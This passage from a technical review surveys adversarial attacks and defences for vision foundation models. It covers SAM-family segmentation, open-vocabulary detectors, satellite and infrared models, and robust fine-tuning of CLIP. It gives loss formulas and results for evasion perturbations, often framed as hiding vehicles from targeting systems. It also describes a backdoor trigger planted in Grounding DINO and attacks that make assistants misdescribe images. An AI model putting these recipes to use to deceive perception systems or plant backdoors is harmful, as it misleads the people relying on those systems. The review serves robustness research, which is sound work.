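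When the synthetic data is good, the scaling law implies that model size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should grow at about the same rate. The team tested this using the same training compute as the previous best model. A network less than a third of that model's size, trained on more images, beat it by about one percentage point, so adding parameters can be a poor use of a fixed compute budget. With more compute, their largest model reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

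The constant E corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about a billion times the compute used for their best model. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled this model. They judged 727 of them invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, a budget of 8/255 can change a picture of a horse enough that people no longer label it a horse. If people would have correctly labelled the 7,371 test pictures that did not fool the model, average human accuracy across the whole test set would be 90.46%, very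 close to the predicted ceiling.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because three researchers from the same team are a very small sample. They also made mistakes on the unaltered versions, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. Invalid pictures account for only a small part of current failures. Excluding them raises the best model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the model still fails on many pictures that people can read. The same ceiling may not apply to larger photographs or smaller attack budgets.

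### Choosing between a large model and an adversarially trained one

The evidence favours a large transformer trained on varied, well-chosen data for handling fog, sensor noise or unfamiliar image styles. But against an attacker who can compute gradients, the training method matters far more than architecture or size. Bai and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50, with 25 million parameters, kept about 35% accuracy under perturbations of 4/255, while a DINOv2 model twelve times as large became almost useless at 3/255. The tasks were different, but Malik and colleagues saw a similar contrast between LLaVA with an ordinary encoder and with an adversarially trained one.

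In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training raised the adversarial score from 0.12 to 0.52 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82% to 74%. It had no statistically significant effect on robustness to corruption. A targeting system that rarely faces a capable attacker could therefore make more mistakes overall with the adversarially trained model.

An adversary who can't compute gradients but can try different coverings falls between these cases. Larger models would resist more of the attempts, though not all. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people pictures behind a heavy geometric mask and asked them to choose among ten kinds of object. The participants were right more than 93% of the time, compared with 26% for ResNet-50 and 87% for a mid-sized DINOv2. A second ResNet-50, which the team fine-tuned on pictures with similar masks, also reached 87%, with less than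 a third of DINOv2's parameters.

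## Attack experiments on open-vocabulary detectors and promptable segmentation models

Classifiers give one label to a whole picture, but software that searches a landscape for vehicles also has to locate them. Two kinds of foundation model can locate objects: open-vocabulary detectors, which draw a box around each object that the user names in free text, and promptable segmentation models, which outline, pixel by pixel, whatever object the user clicks on or draws a box around. Researchers have attacked the best-known segmentation model, Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), and its successors many times since 2023. They have tested evasion attacks on open-vocabulary detectors much less often.

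### How the two designs work

An ordinary detector can find only the classes in its training labels. Grounding DINO replaces that fixed list with a text prompt such as "cat. dog. horse." *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) describes how it works. An image encoder extracts visual features at several scales, and a language model, BERT, turns the prompt into word embeddings. A fusion module combines the two. The model then uses the words to select promising parts of the image, and a decoder refines these into boxes. Each box gets a score for each word, based on how similar their features are, and the detector reports the boxes whose scores exceed a threshold.

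CLIP always chooses a description from its list, so an attacker who wants to hide a tank has to make another description score higher. A detector can report nothing, so if a box scores 0.62 for "tank" and the threshold is 0.5, lowering the score to 0.45 hides the tank even if no other word fits. An attacker can also interfere with the text input as well as the image.

SAM's image encoder, a vision transformer, turns a picture into an embedding, and its prompt encoder does the same for a click or a box. A small decoder combines the two embeddings and scores every pixel, and the pixels that score above zero form the mask. The masks have no labels, so SAM can outline a tank without identifying it as one. Because the image encoder doesn't use the prompt, SAM can run it once per picture and reuse the embedding for every prompt. This saves computation, but an attacker who corrupts the embedding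 can spoil every mask made from it.

### Removing and replacing SAM's masks

The usual measure of success is intersection over union, the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover. It is 100% for identical masks and 0% for masks that don't overlap.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Attack-SAM*, tried to make SAM return an empty mask. With y as the decoder's pixel scores, their attack looks for

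$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\max\big(y(x+\delta),\,-10\big)+10\big\|^2$$

This pushes the scores down to −10, a typical value for background. The maximum makes the attack ignore pixels that already score lower and concentrate on those still in the mask. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the overlap with SAM's original mask to 4.9%, compared with 16.4% without the maximum.

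That attack was designed for an attacker who knows where the user will click. When the user clicked somewhere else, 42.3% of the overlap remained. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to 12.5% by computing the perturbation against 100 clicks at once, and to 9.7% with 400.

Shen, Li and Wang (2024), in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, aimed to hide an object wherever the user clicked within a chosen rectangle. They computed the perturbation against a grid of clicks and tested it with a random click. On the smallest version of SAM, a perturbation budget of 2/255 reduced the overlap to 3.0%. Attack-SAM, aimed at the centre of the rectangle, reduced it to 20.6%.

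A targeted attack tries to make SAM draw the mask it would draw on a different picture, so higher overlap with that mask means a more successful attack. In *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) first attacked the whole model using 100 clicks. The resulting masks overlapped the target masks by 57.6% for those clicks and 47.0% for new ones. Adding clicks helped with new prompts, but different clicks pulled the perturbation in different directions. The team then ignored the decoder and made the picture's embedding match the target picture's embedding. This raised the overlap to 75.7% without needing to guess the prompt. That this simpler attack worked better is good evidence that the shared embedding is a weak point.

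Targeted attacks transferred poorly to larger versions of SAM. Even after Zheng and colleagues refined the method, perturbations computed on the smallest version led the two larger ones to produce masks that overlapped the target masks by 30.9% and 26.6%. Some of that overlap is probably chance, because SAM draws both the target mask and the attacked mask around the same click. A badly tuned version of the attack still produced an overlap of about 14%.

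Attacks that hide an object transferred much better. Shen and colleagues' basic attack left 40.8% of the mask overlap on the largest SAM at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Randomly rescaling the image's frequency components during the search made the perturbation less dependent on the frequencies one model used, and reduced the overlap to 9.3%.

Results on related models varied widely. At 8/255, the overlap was 2.6% on the smallest HQ-SAM, which closely resembles the original SAM, and 57.0% on MobileSAM, a compact version. The figures for EfficientSAM, another compact version, look unreliable because the overlap barely changed, from 11.8% to 11.4%, when the budget rose eightfold from 2/255 to 16/255. Something other than the perturbation may have lowered these scores, such as a comparison with masks from a different model. Shen and colleagues also fooled Meta's online demonstration with a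 few hand-picked images, but some clicks in the attacked region still worked.

### One perturbation for every picture

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker can add to any picture, including one they have never seen. Such a pattern is harder to find, but it suits video, where the attacker may have no time to compute anything.

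DarkSAM (2024), the first universal attack on SAM, alters both the pixels and the frequency components of an image. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with pixel changes limited to 10/255, DarkSAM lowered SAM's average score on two video collections by 98%, but that of SAM 2, Meta's successor for video, by only 22%.

SAM 2 takes a prompt on the first frame and follows the object through the video. It stores features from earlier frames in a memory and uses them to interpret the current one. Attacking a single frame has little effect because the memory still holds good information from the surrounding frames.

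Zhou and colleagues designed a universal attack, UAP-SAM2, to make the object's pixels resemble background, move each frame's features away from those of the unaltered frame, and make consecutive frames look different so that the model's memory misleads it. To avoid depending on one prompt, they divided each frame into 256 regions and used a random prompt in each. On the smallest SAM 2, the average overlap with the object's true outline fell to 37.7% for clicks and 47.8% for boxes, from about 76% or more without the attack. The attack seriously degraded segmentation but did not make the objects vanish, although the paper's title implies that it does.

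SAM 3 accepts a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object, so it combines detection with segmentation. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, explain how it decides what to report. Each candidate object i gets its own score $\ell_i$, and the whole image gets one score p for whether the concept is present at all. The final score is

$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\cdot\sigma(p)$$

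where σ turns a score into a probability. Suppose two vehicles have individual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the presence probability is 0.95. Their final scores are 0.86 and 0.76, both above the usual threshold of 0.5. If an attacker lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the scores become 0.45 and 0.40, and both vehicles disappear.

Wang and colleagues trained a universal perturbation on 100 images, using one graphics processor. They measured its effect by average precision, which is 100 when a model finds every object accurately with no false alarms. At a perturbation size of 8/255, SAM 3's average precision across five datasets fell from 59.4 to 18.7, but at 4/255 it fell only to 56.7. The same perturbation lowered the score of the updated SAM 3.1 from 45.8 to 13.7, though the two models are closely related.

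The presence score mattered less than the formula suggests. When the attack designed for SAM 3 targeted that score without the individual ones, average precision stayed at 57.3. A version of GRAT, a 2024 attack on the original SAM, lowered it to 21.8, almost as low as the full SAM 3 attack did. Removing the part of the SAM 3 attack that disrupts the image features weakened it more than removing any other part. The main weakness still seems to be the image features that all prompts share.

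Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, compared three kinds of prompt in attacks on SAM 3 and two of its variants. With text prompts on video, the average overlap with the true outlines fell from 70.2% to 4.6%. On a different video collection, it fell from 75.8% to 17.5% with clicks and from 77.9% to 37.3% with boxes. The text figure may be low partly because the perturbation was trained and tested on the same collection. The click and box results are easier to compare because they come from the same collection, and overlap fell clearly less with boxes.

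These results don't show robustness improving steadily from one model generation to the next. Wang and colleagues retrained DarkSAM to attack SAM 3, but it had no effect, leaving average precision at 59.5. Newer attacks, however, made SAM 3 miss most objects.

### Defences for the SAM family

Simple defences have done badly. In the 2025 study of SAM 2, removing some of the model's parameters and deliberately degrading the video each lowered performance on unaltered video without restoring it on attacked video.

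Wang and colleagues tested three defences on SAM 3:

- **Combining several wordings.** They queried SAM 3 with four versions of each phrase, such as "a photo of" the object, and kept only masks with a high enough average score. Average precision on unaltered images fell from 59.4 to 16.6, which is worse than the undefended model's score under attack.
- **Retraining the final stages.** They trained the part of SAM 3 that locates objects and scores their presence on a mixture of clean and attacked images, but left the image encoder alone. The original perturbation still lowered average precision from 60.6 to 20.8.
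- **Filtering unstable detections in video.** They discarded objects whose scores or outlines changed too much between frames. With an attack on the first frame only, average precision on later frames was 43.5 without the filter. With the filter, it was 31.4 even when there was no attack.

Wang and colleagues also designed a new perturbation against the retrained model, which had an average precision of 32.3 under that attack. This doesn't show that the defence resists adaptive attackers. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the original perturbation, so the model's worst-case average precision is 20.8 or lower. The new attack must have been poorly optimised.

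None of these defences makes the image encoder itself more resistant to attack, although most of the evidence suggests that the encoder is the weak part. ASAM is a version of SAM fine-tuned on adversarial examples, but the attack studies on SAM and SAM 2 described here didn't test it, so it is unclear how much a more resistant encoder would help.

### Evasion attacks on open-vocabulary detectors

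A short search in December 2026 found only one study that ran evasion attacks on open-vocabulary detectors. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two such detectors, Grounding DINO and GLIP, alongside detectors with fixed classes. They used an attack called EBAD to compute perturbations of up to 10/255 on four older fixed-class detectors, and tested them on 5,000 photographs from COCO. The table gives the percentage of its mean average precision that each detector lost. The overall column uses a looser standard for box accuracy than the last two columns.

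| Detector | Accepts free text | Random noise | Attack, all objects | Attack, small objects | Attack, large objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | No | 5.3% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 20.9% |
| DETR | No | 5.5% | 25.5% | 33.2% | 26.9% |
| RTMDet-X | No | 3.8% | 9.8% | 19.2% | 7.2% |
| GLIP, Swin-T | Yes | 3.3% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | Yes | 2.9% | 9.1% | 16.9% | 8.0% |
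| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | Yes | 2.5% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 3.5% |

The open-vocabulary detectors lost much less accuracy than Faster R-CNN and DETR. But RTMDet-X, a recent detector with fixed classes, did about as well as the smaller Grounding DINO, so the advantage may come from newer designs and training methods, not from learning to match images with text. Small objects were easier to hide from every detector, which matters for vehicles photographed from a distance.

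The choice of surrogates probably favoured the open-vocabulary models as well. All four surrogates in the table were older fixed-class detectors and, as with assistants, attacks seem to transfer better between similar models. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues used pairs of surrogates. When they replaced Faster R-CNN with GLIP in one pair, the smaller Grounding DINO's loss rose from 5.8% to 8.0%, while the loss for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 fell from 15.1% to 12.2%.

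With full access to GLIP, EBAD removed only 14.9% of its mean average precision, compared with 8.0% to 43.4% for six fixed-class detectors. This is weak evidence that GLIP is robust, because the attack was weak. On Faster R-CNN, EBAD removed 22.4%, while TOG, another white-box attack, removed 55.6% in ten steps. EBAD also did slightly more damage to DETR when computed on RetinaNet than on DETR itself, which shouldn't happen if a white-box attack is working well. Nguyen and colleagues didn't run TOG on GLIP or Grounding DINO.

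The damage also depends on the type of attack. On Faster R-CNN, the version of TOG that hides objects removed 30.8% of mean average precision, while the version that invents objects removed 14.8%. We found no comparable breakdown by attack type for any open-vocabulary detector, and no evasion tests of OWL-ViT or YOLO-World, two other widely used models. We also found no white-box test of Grounding DINO, so its vulnerability to a strong attacker who has its weights is essentially unmeasured.

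### Altered backgrounds and planted triggers

*Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on unusual images, including a set with "adversarial" backgrounds. Mean average precision fell from 42.5 to 22.8 for OWL-ViT and from 49.8 to 24.6 for YOLO-World, but only from 40.4 to 34.7 for Grounding DINO. The images came from an existing benchmark and were not optimised against these detectors, so this was a test of unfamiliar scenes rather than an attack. The text prompts listed only the kinds of object present in each picture, which made false alarms less likely.

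Raj and Arora studied a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a visual trigger. In their scenario, a user pays an outside company to adapt Grounding DINO to a small collection of images. The company leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds learned values, called prompt tokens, to its image and text encoders. It trains the tokens so that a small patch on any object makes the detector report a bus.

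On a collection of vehicle photographs, the patch worked on 79% of objects, although its sides were only a tenth as long as the object's. On images without the patch, the adapted model had a mean average precision of 64.9, compared with 61.5 for the original, so ordinary testing wouldn't have revealed the problem. The attack also worked on GLIP, with success rates between 84% and 100% across six collections.

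The attack succeeded 8% of the time when the attacker tuned only the text tokens, compared with 64% when the attacker tuned only the image tokens. The text tokens helped mainly when the attacker tuned both. Because the original weights stay unchanged, a suspicious user could remove the backdoor by discarding the added parts, but would lose the extra accuracy they provide.

### Whether a free choice of prompts helps the defender

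In Raj and Arora's experiments, the backdoor's success rate depended heavily on the wording of the query. It was 79% for "bus", 71% for "buses", 49% for "omnibus" and 4% for "a bus". Raj and Arora suspect that the backdoor had overfitted to one exact wording and that training on several wordings would fix this.

Even with the wording "a bus", which mostly stopped the patch from producing false buses, the detector's mean average precision fell from 62.9 on clean images to 29.4 on images with the patch. Rewording may therefore be better at preventing false detections, such as an ambulance reported as a tank, than at revealing a tank that someone is trying to hide.

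For evasion attacks, variety in prompts can help the attacker. Wang and colleagues' perturbation lowered SAM 3's average precision to 46.0 when trained with one phrase per image, and to 18.7 when trained with four. In their 2026 attack, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to generate alternative wordings, chose the one that SAM 3 detected most confidently, and computed the perturbation against it. An attacker can thus prepare for rewording in advance. Zheng and colleagues' attack on the embedding needs no prompts.

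Attacks were less effective against box prompts than against clicks, probably because a box gives the model more information about the object's position. But drawing an accurate box requires already knowing where the object is. In Grounded SAM, Grounding DINO generates SAM's box prompts from the same altered image, so much of this benefit could disappear.

Rewording the prompt might help Grounding DINO more than SAM 3, because Grounding DINO uses the text to help select and refine its boxes. Testing this would require computing a perturbation against "tank" and then querying the detector with phrases such as "armoured vehicle" or "tracked vehicle". The benefit would also depend on how the system combines the answers. If it accepts a detection from any of five wordings, an attacker has to fool all five to hide a tank, but only one to create a false target. If all five must agree, fooling one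 is enough to hide a tank, but creating a false target requires fooling all five.

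## Tests of models for satellite and aerial imagery

Most of the attacks described so far used photographs taken at ground level. Satellite and drone images look different, so developers have built separate Earth-observation foundation models for them. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) evaluates 89 such models. They fall into three main families:

- Masked-image models, such as SatMAE, learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image.
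- Contrastive models, such as RemoteCLIP, learn to match images with captions, as CLIP does.
- Language-based models, such as GeoChat, are VLMs that answer questions about overhead images.

In *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Huang and Hu (2026) point out that overhead images often contain many objects scattered across a cluttered background, whereas an ordinary photograph usually has a dominant subject. A vehicle may be only a few pixels long. The same kind of place can also look very different depending on the season, light and camera height.

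Many satellites record near-infrared light as well as red, green and blue, and hyperspectral sensors record hundreds of narrow bands. Radar sends out microwaves and measures their reflections, so it works at night and through cloud. Thermal cameras record the heat objects give off. Extra bands give a digital attacker more values to change, which should make attacks easier if Goodfellow and colleagues are right that larger inputs are more vulnerable. But they may make physical deception harder, because paint that matches grass in visible light can still stand out in near-infrared.

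### Natural damage to overhead images

In *REOBench*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the three families on six tasks, including scene classification, object detection and answering questions. They altered high-resolution optical images in 12 ways, each at five strengths. Three alterations imitate environmental conditions (cloud, haze and changes in brightness), six imitate equipment faults (two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, missing data and compression), and three are geometric (rotation, scaling and shifting).

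None of the 12 is adversarial, so REOBench measures only corruption robustness. Its main score is the accuracy on unaltered images minus the average accuracy on altered ones:

| Family | Points lost, scene classification | Points lost, segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-image | 12.2 to 29.4 | 8.6 to 10.4 |
| Contrastive | 5.1 to 8.3 | 5.2 to 7.8 |
| Language-based | 3.9 to 5.0 | Not tested |

Li and colleagues suggest that matching images with text teaches a model to recognise general content, while reconstructing pixels makes it sensitive to fine detail. But a model that loses less accuracy on damaged images isn't always more accurate on them. GeoChat lost only 4.1 points in scene classification, but it started at 65.9%. The larger version of GeoRSCLIP, a contrastive model, lost 5.6 points and still averaged 91.8%. In segmentation, the masked-image model ScaleMAE lost more than the contrastive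 models but remained more accurate than all of them on these images.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of damage. Motion blur alone reduced the larger GeoRSCLIP's accuracy from 97.4% to 71.0%.

### What task-specific models can withstand

In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) tested 23 classifiers and 20 detectors on overhead images. Every classifier's accuracy fell below 0.05% under AutoAttack, so foundation models can hardly do worse than these older task-specific models against a strong white-box attack.

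The rankings also show that resistance to natural damage is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, ranked first or second under every kind of noise and weather tested, but it dropped out of the top five when the attacker placed adversarial patches next to the targets instead of on them.

Software that compares images from two dates gives an attacker more options. One such task, semantic change detection, identifies where the land has changed and what it changed from and to, such as a field that became a building. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six task-specific models on four datasets, using ten steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 2/255. Their main score, out of 100, counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model detects the change and names the right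 land types. The models' average scores fell from 61.5–76.0 to 8.0–11.3. Random noise within the same budget lowered the score by less than 0.1 percent.

An attacker may be unable to alter an image already in an archive, but altering only the later image still reduced the score by 53% to 70%, compared with 85% to 90% for altering both.

The models still detected many of the changes but usually misidentified their type. The score for locating change, regardless of type, fell by only 23% to 32%. This smaller drop doesn't show that change detection is robust, because the attack targeted the combined result. When Yu and colleagues targeted the change map itself, as someone trying to hide a new building would, its score fell by 70% to 86%.

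### Weaknesses inherited from public models

White-box results matter less if outsiders can't get the weights. Perturbations computed on one of Yu and colleagues' models reduced another model's score by only 4.4% on average. The largest reduction was 26.6%, between two models with the same encoder design, and the reduction in the other direction was 12.8%. The attacks were basic and had a small budget, so these figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Still, the results suggest that separately designed models give some protection, but less when they share an encoder design.

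*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) studies a more direct problem created by reusing a public network. A developer builds a classifier by taking a network trained on ImageNet and retraining only its last layer or last few layers on overhead images. The attacker knows which public network the developer started from but has neither the finished classifier nor any overhead images.

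The attack picks 12 of the public network's internal features, favouring ones that tend to vary together, and looks for a single perturbation that drives them to extreme values:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{12}\big(t_i-\phi_i(x+\delta)\big)^2\Big],\qquad t_i=\mu_i+10\,\sigma_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the value of feature i, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are its usual mean and standard deviation. The target $t_i$ is ten standard deviations above that mean. Because the developer froze the layers that compute these features, the finished classifier receives the same distorted values.

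The attack used only ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. It reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 94.5% to 14.4% on UCM, a set of aerial images in 21 classes, and from 90.4% to 6.8% on AID, a larger set. Across four networks, accuracy fell by an average of about 75 percentage points on UCM and 80 on AID.

The perturbations also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built from other public networks, by an average of 48 points on UCM and 60 on AID. These networks had mostly been trained on ImageNet too, so they may have learned similar features. Bai, Tian and colleagues used fairly small, older networks and classifiers that were mostly frozen. Retraining every layer might reduce the inherited weakness, but many Earth-observation assistants keep their encoders frozen.

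### Making assistants describe another place

Similar attacks work on assistants that interpret overhead images. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) used five CLIP encoders as surrogates, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, to make assistants describe one kind of land as another. They scored success much as in the O-Attack tests.

The attack was tested with targets from two image collections. It succeeded 72.0% and 75.0% of the time on GeoChat, and 70.8% and 72.6% on TeoChat, another assistant for overhead images. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, was about as vulnerable, at 73.2% and 80.8%, so specialised training seems to have given little protection. On GPT-5-mini, the rates were 50.0% and 70.6%.

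Methods designed for ordinary photographs did much worse. M-Attack's success rates on GPT-5-mini were 11.8% and 20.4%. An older method that randomly shuffles blocks of the image during the search reached 29.6% and 39.4%. Fu and colleagues think shuffling helps by making the perturbation less dependent on one layout. Their own attack also shuffles blocks, and it matches the target as a whole and patch by patch.

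These results concern whole scenes rather than individual objects. Making a model describe farmland as a harbour may be easier than making it report one extra vehicle in a field, because the attacker can use the entire image.

### Infrared images and false signs of heat

In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) designed a single perturbation to add to any infrared image. It combines a correction learned on one CLIP encoder with a fixed pattern that resembles warm and cool air mixing. They tested the perturbation on five encoders, including that one, and compared it with four patterns that imitate known infrared effects.

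| Pattern | Changed scene class, average | Average pixel change, share of range | Damage to Qwen's answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirflowAttack | 48.5% | 1.7% | 18.0 |
| Stripe noise | 37.0% | 7.5% | 21.4 |
| Turbulence | 33.6% | 4.2% | 30.1 |
| Hot and cold blocks | 29.2% | 8.5% | 23.2 |
| Sensor drift | 27.7% | 7.5% | 16.9 |

AirflowAttack changed the predicted scene class most often and altered the image least on average. But the other four patterns weren't optimised against a model, so they aren't strong baselines. In a smaller test on one encoder, the airflow pattern succeeded 38.5% of the time without the learned correction and 47.9% with it, so most of the effect didn't require the correction. Three of the four simpler patterns did more damage than AirflowAttack to the answers of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose assistant.

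The average change is small, but the perturbation may be visible in places because its limit, 100/255, is far higher than in most other tests. With a limit of 20/255, the average success rate was only 12.9%.

Su and colleagues also report a different test, in which the encoder chose the closest of 1,000 captions instead of a scene class. The perturbation changed between 94.4% and 98.8% of these results, depending on the encoder. If an image of a beach has a similarity of 0.301 with "waves on a sandy beach" and 0.300 with "a beach beside green water", a tiny shift can reverse their order. This counts as a change even though the encoder still matches the image with a beach. In the first test, a shift counts only if it moves the image from "beach" to another class, such as "harbour". The 48.5% from that test is therefore more useful to anyone worried about misidentified scenes. Neither test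 requires the original answer to have been correct.

GeoRSCLIP, one of the two encoders trained on overhead images, changed its predicted scene class 51.7% of the time, more than any other encoder except the one used to compute the attack. Yet it was among the most accurate models on damaged images in REOBench.

Some assistants also described heat patterns that were not in the original image, such as temperature gradients and rising warm air. Su and colleagues interpret this as greater confidence in false evidence. Under attack, accuracy on questions about infrared cues rose from 86.6% to 94.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 81.1% to 82.9% for InstructBLIP, but fell for the other four assistants.

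Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model is more confident, and a score that rises when a model describes false heat may go up with any mention of heat. The four simpler patterns also raised Qwen's score to about 94%, so the effect isn't specific to AirflowAttack. It could still mislead an analyst, who might take a description of warm air as independent support for the model's conclusion.

It is also unclear how many of the images came from thermal cameras, because Su and colleagues call them "infrared-style" and took some of them from collections known mainly for ordinary colour pictures. They added the pattern digitally and didn't try to produce it with real heat.

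### Defences built for overhead imagery

Some defences use knowledge of how a sensor works. Fu and colleagues describe one for radar that uses the physics of reflected microwaves to filter out information irrelevant to the target. Another, for hyperspectral images, uses the wider scene to make each pixel's label harder to change. A third, for drones, tries to recover the parts of an object that an adversarial patch covers. Researchers have also adapted adversarial training and diffusion purification to overhead images.

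These methods could help if an attacker's changes break physical rules that real images follow, but an attacker who knows the rules can search for changes that follow them. Fu and colleagues also cite a radar attack that uses a model of how microwaves scatter.

Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021), in *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, tested adversarial training on a network that outlines roofs. On images similar to the training data, attacks reduced the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 74% to 63% without the defence, and from 72% to 68% with it. A third network, trained on extra images but not on attacked ones, fell from 85% to 77%, a larger drop than the defended network's, but it was still more accurate under attack.

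That comparison used a single-step attack with a perturbation limit of 2/255, so both networks are probably less robust than it suggests. In Yu and colleagues' tests at the same limit, single-step attacks did a little over half as much damage as ten-step ones. A stronger attack could easily reverse the two networks' ranking.

### Whether anyone would attack remote sensing

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks are "not a real threat" in most remote sensing, because much of the work, such as mapping land cover, is neither urgent nor safety-critical, and fooling the software from the ground would require very large physical changes. They mainly tested whether adversarial training had other benefits, such as helping a network work in new regions. It helped only slightly, and extra training images helped much more.

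Their argument is convincing for many scientific maps, because few people gain from having a forest mislabelled and analysts usually have time to check surprising results. A physical attack would also be difficult. An image in the UCM collection covers a square about 77 metres wide, so reproducing a perturbation across all of it would mean altering nearly 6,000 square metres of ground.

The argument is much weaker when the people being observed benefit from the model's mistakes. A company may want to hide illegal building or logging from inspectors, and an army may want its vehicles to look like something else. Selecting targets from a drone's video is also urgent and safety-critical, so it falls outside the cases Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues had in mind.

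Anyone who can alter image files before they are analyzed, including a supplier or an intruder in the delivery system, can use the digital attacks described here without changing anything on the ground. Automated analysis of images from untrusted sources is vulnerable to the same attacks.

A physical attack may need to cover only a small area if it aims to disguise one object. A six-metre vehicle is about 20 pixels long at 30 centimetres per pixel, but 120 pixels long at 5 centimetres per pixel, a resolution typical of images from low-flying aircraft. A pattern painted on the vehicle's roof could contain far more visible detail at the finer resolution.

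## Experiments with adversarial fine-tuning

Most of the attacks described so far change what the image encoder produces, so a more robust encoder could protect every system that uses it. Most research groups lack the computing power to repeat CLIP's pretraining on attacked images, so they usually rely on adversarial fine-tuning, a short period of further training on such images.

The difficulty is keeping CLIP's ability to recognise things that aren't in the fine-tuning images, so researchers test it on datasets not used for fine-tuning.

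### Two ways to train a more robust encoder

TeCoA, the first of these methods, dates from 2022. It treats CLIP as a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, attacks each training photograph, and adjusts the image encoder so that the attacked photograph still matches the right label. *Robust CLIP*, the paper that introduced the second method, FARE, gives TeCoA's loss for a photograph x with correct label y as

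$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here z is the attacked photograph, φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder and $t_k$ is the description of class k. Training alternates between PGD attacks and updates as usual, but changes only the image encoder.

FARE uses neither labels nor text. Its loss is

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

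where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is an unchanged copy of CLIP's encoder. An attacked photograph of a tank should get the same embedding that CLIP originally gave the clean photograph, whatever descriptions a user later compares it with.

TeCoA protects only the comparisons between images and ImageNet's labels. ImageNet has a single label for tanks, so TeCoA's loss doesn't train the encoder to distinguish different models of tank. FARE's loss penalises the encoder for losing these distinctions, because the embeddings would move away from those of the original encoder.

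TeCoA's training attacks are also narrow. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, ran TeCoA's and FARE's attacks on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. TeCoA's attack lowered the photographs' average cosine similarity with the label from 0.285 to 0.120, but with a detailed caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. FARE's attack lowered these similarities to 0.170 and 0.157. An encoder trained with TeCoA is therefore trained less to resist changes to parts of the picture other than the labelled object.

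The results show this overfitting. In Waseda and colleagues' tests, a model trained with TeCoA at 4/255 correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered ImageNet photographs but averaged only 43.3% on 16 held-out datasets, while FARE scored about 50% on both. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced PMG-AFT, a refinement of TeCoA that penalises the model when its outputs drift from the original CLIP's. Xing and colleagues saw a similar pattern with this method. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the original on unaltered ImageNet photographs (61.7% against 59.8%) but worse on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions (21.5% against 33.3%).

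Fine-tuning causes some of this damage even without adversarial images. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, its accuracy on ImageNet rose to 67.2%, but its average accuracy on 14 held-out datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5%.

### Replacing the encoder inside LLaVA

LLaVA's projection layer learned to convert the original CLIP encoder's embeddings. TeCoA's loss depends only on angles, so doubling an embedding's length wouldn't change it. The projection layer does respond to length, so a TeCoA encoder may produce embeddings with lengths outside the range the layer was trained on. FARE's loss covers both length and direction. If that loss reached zero, the new encoder would give clean images their original embeddings, and nothing else in the system would need retraining.

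*Robust CLIP* also proves that a small change in an embedding can't change its similarity to any text by much. In slightly simplified form,

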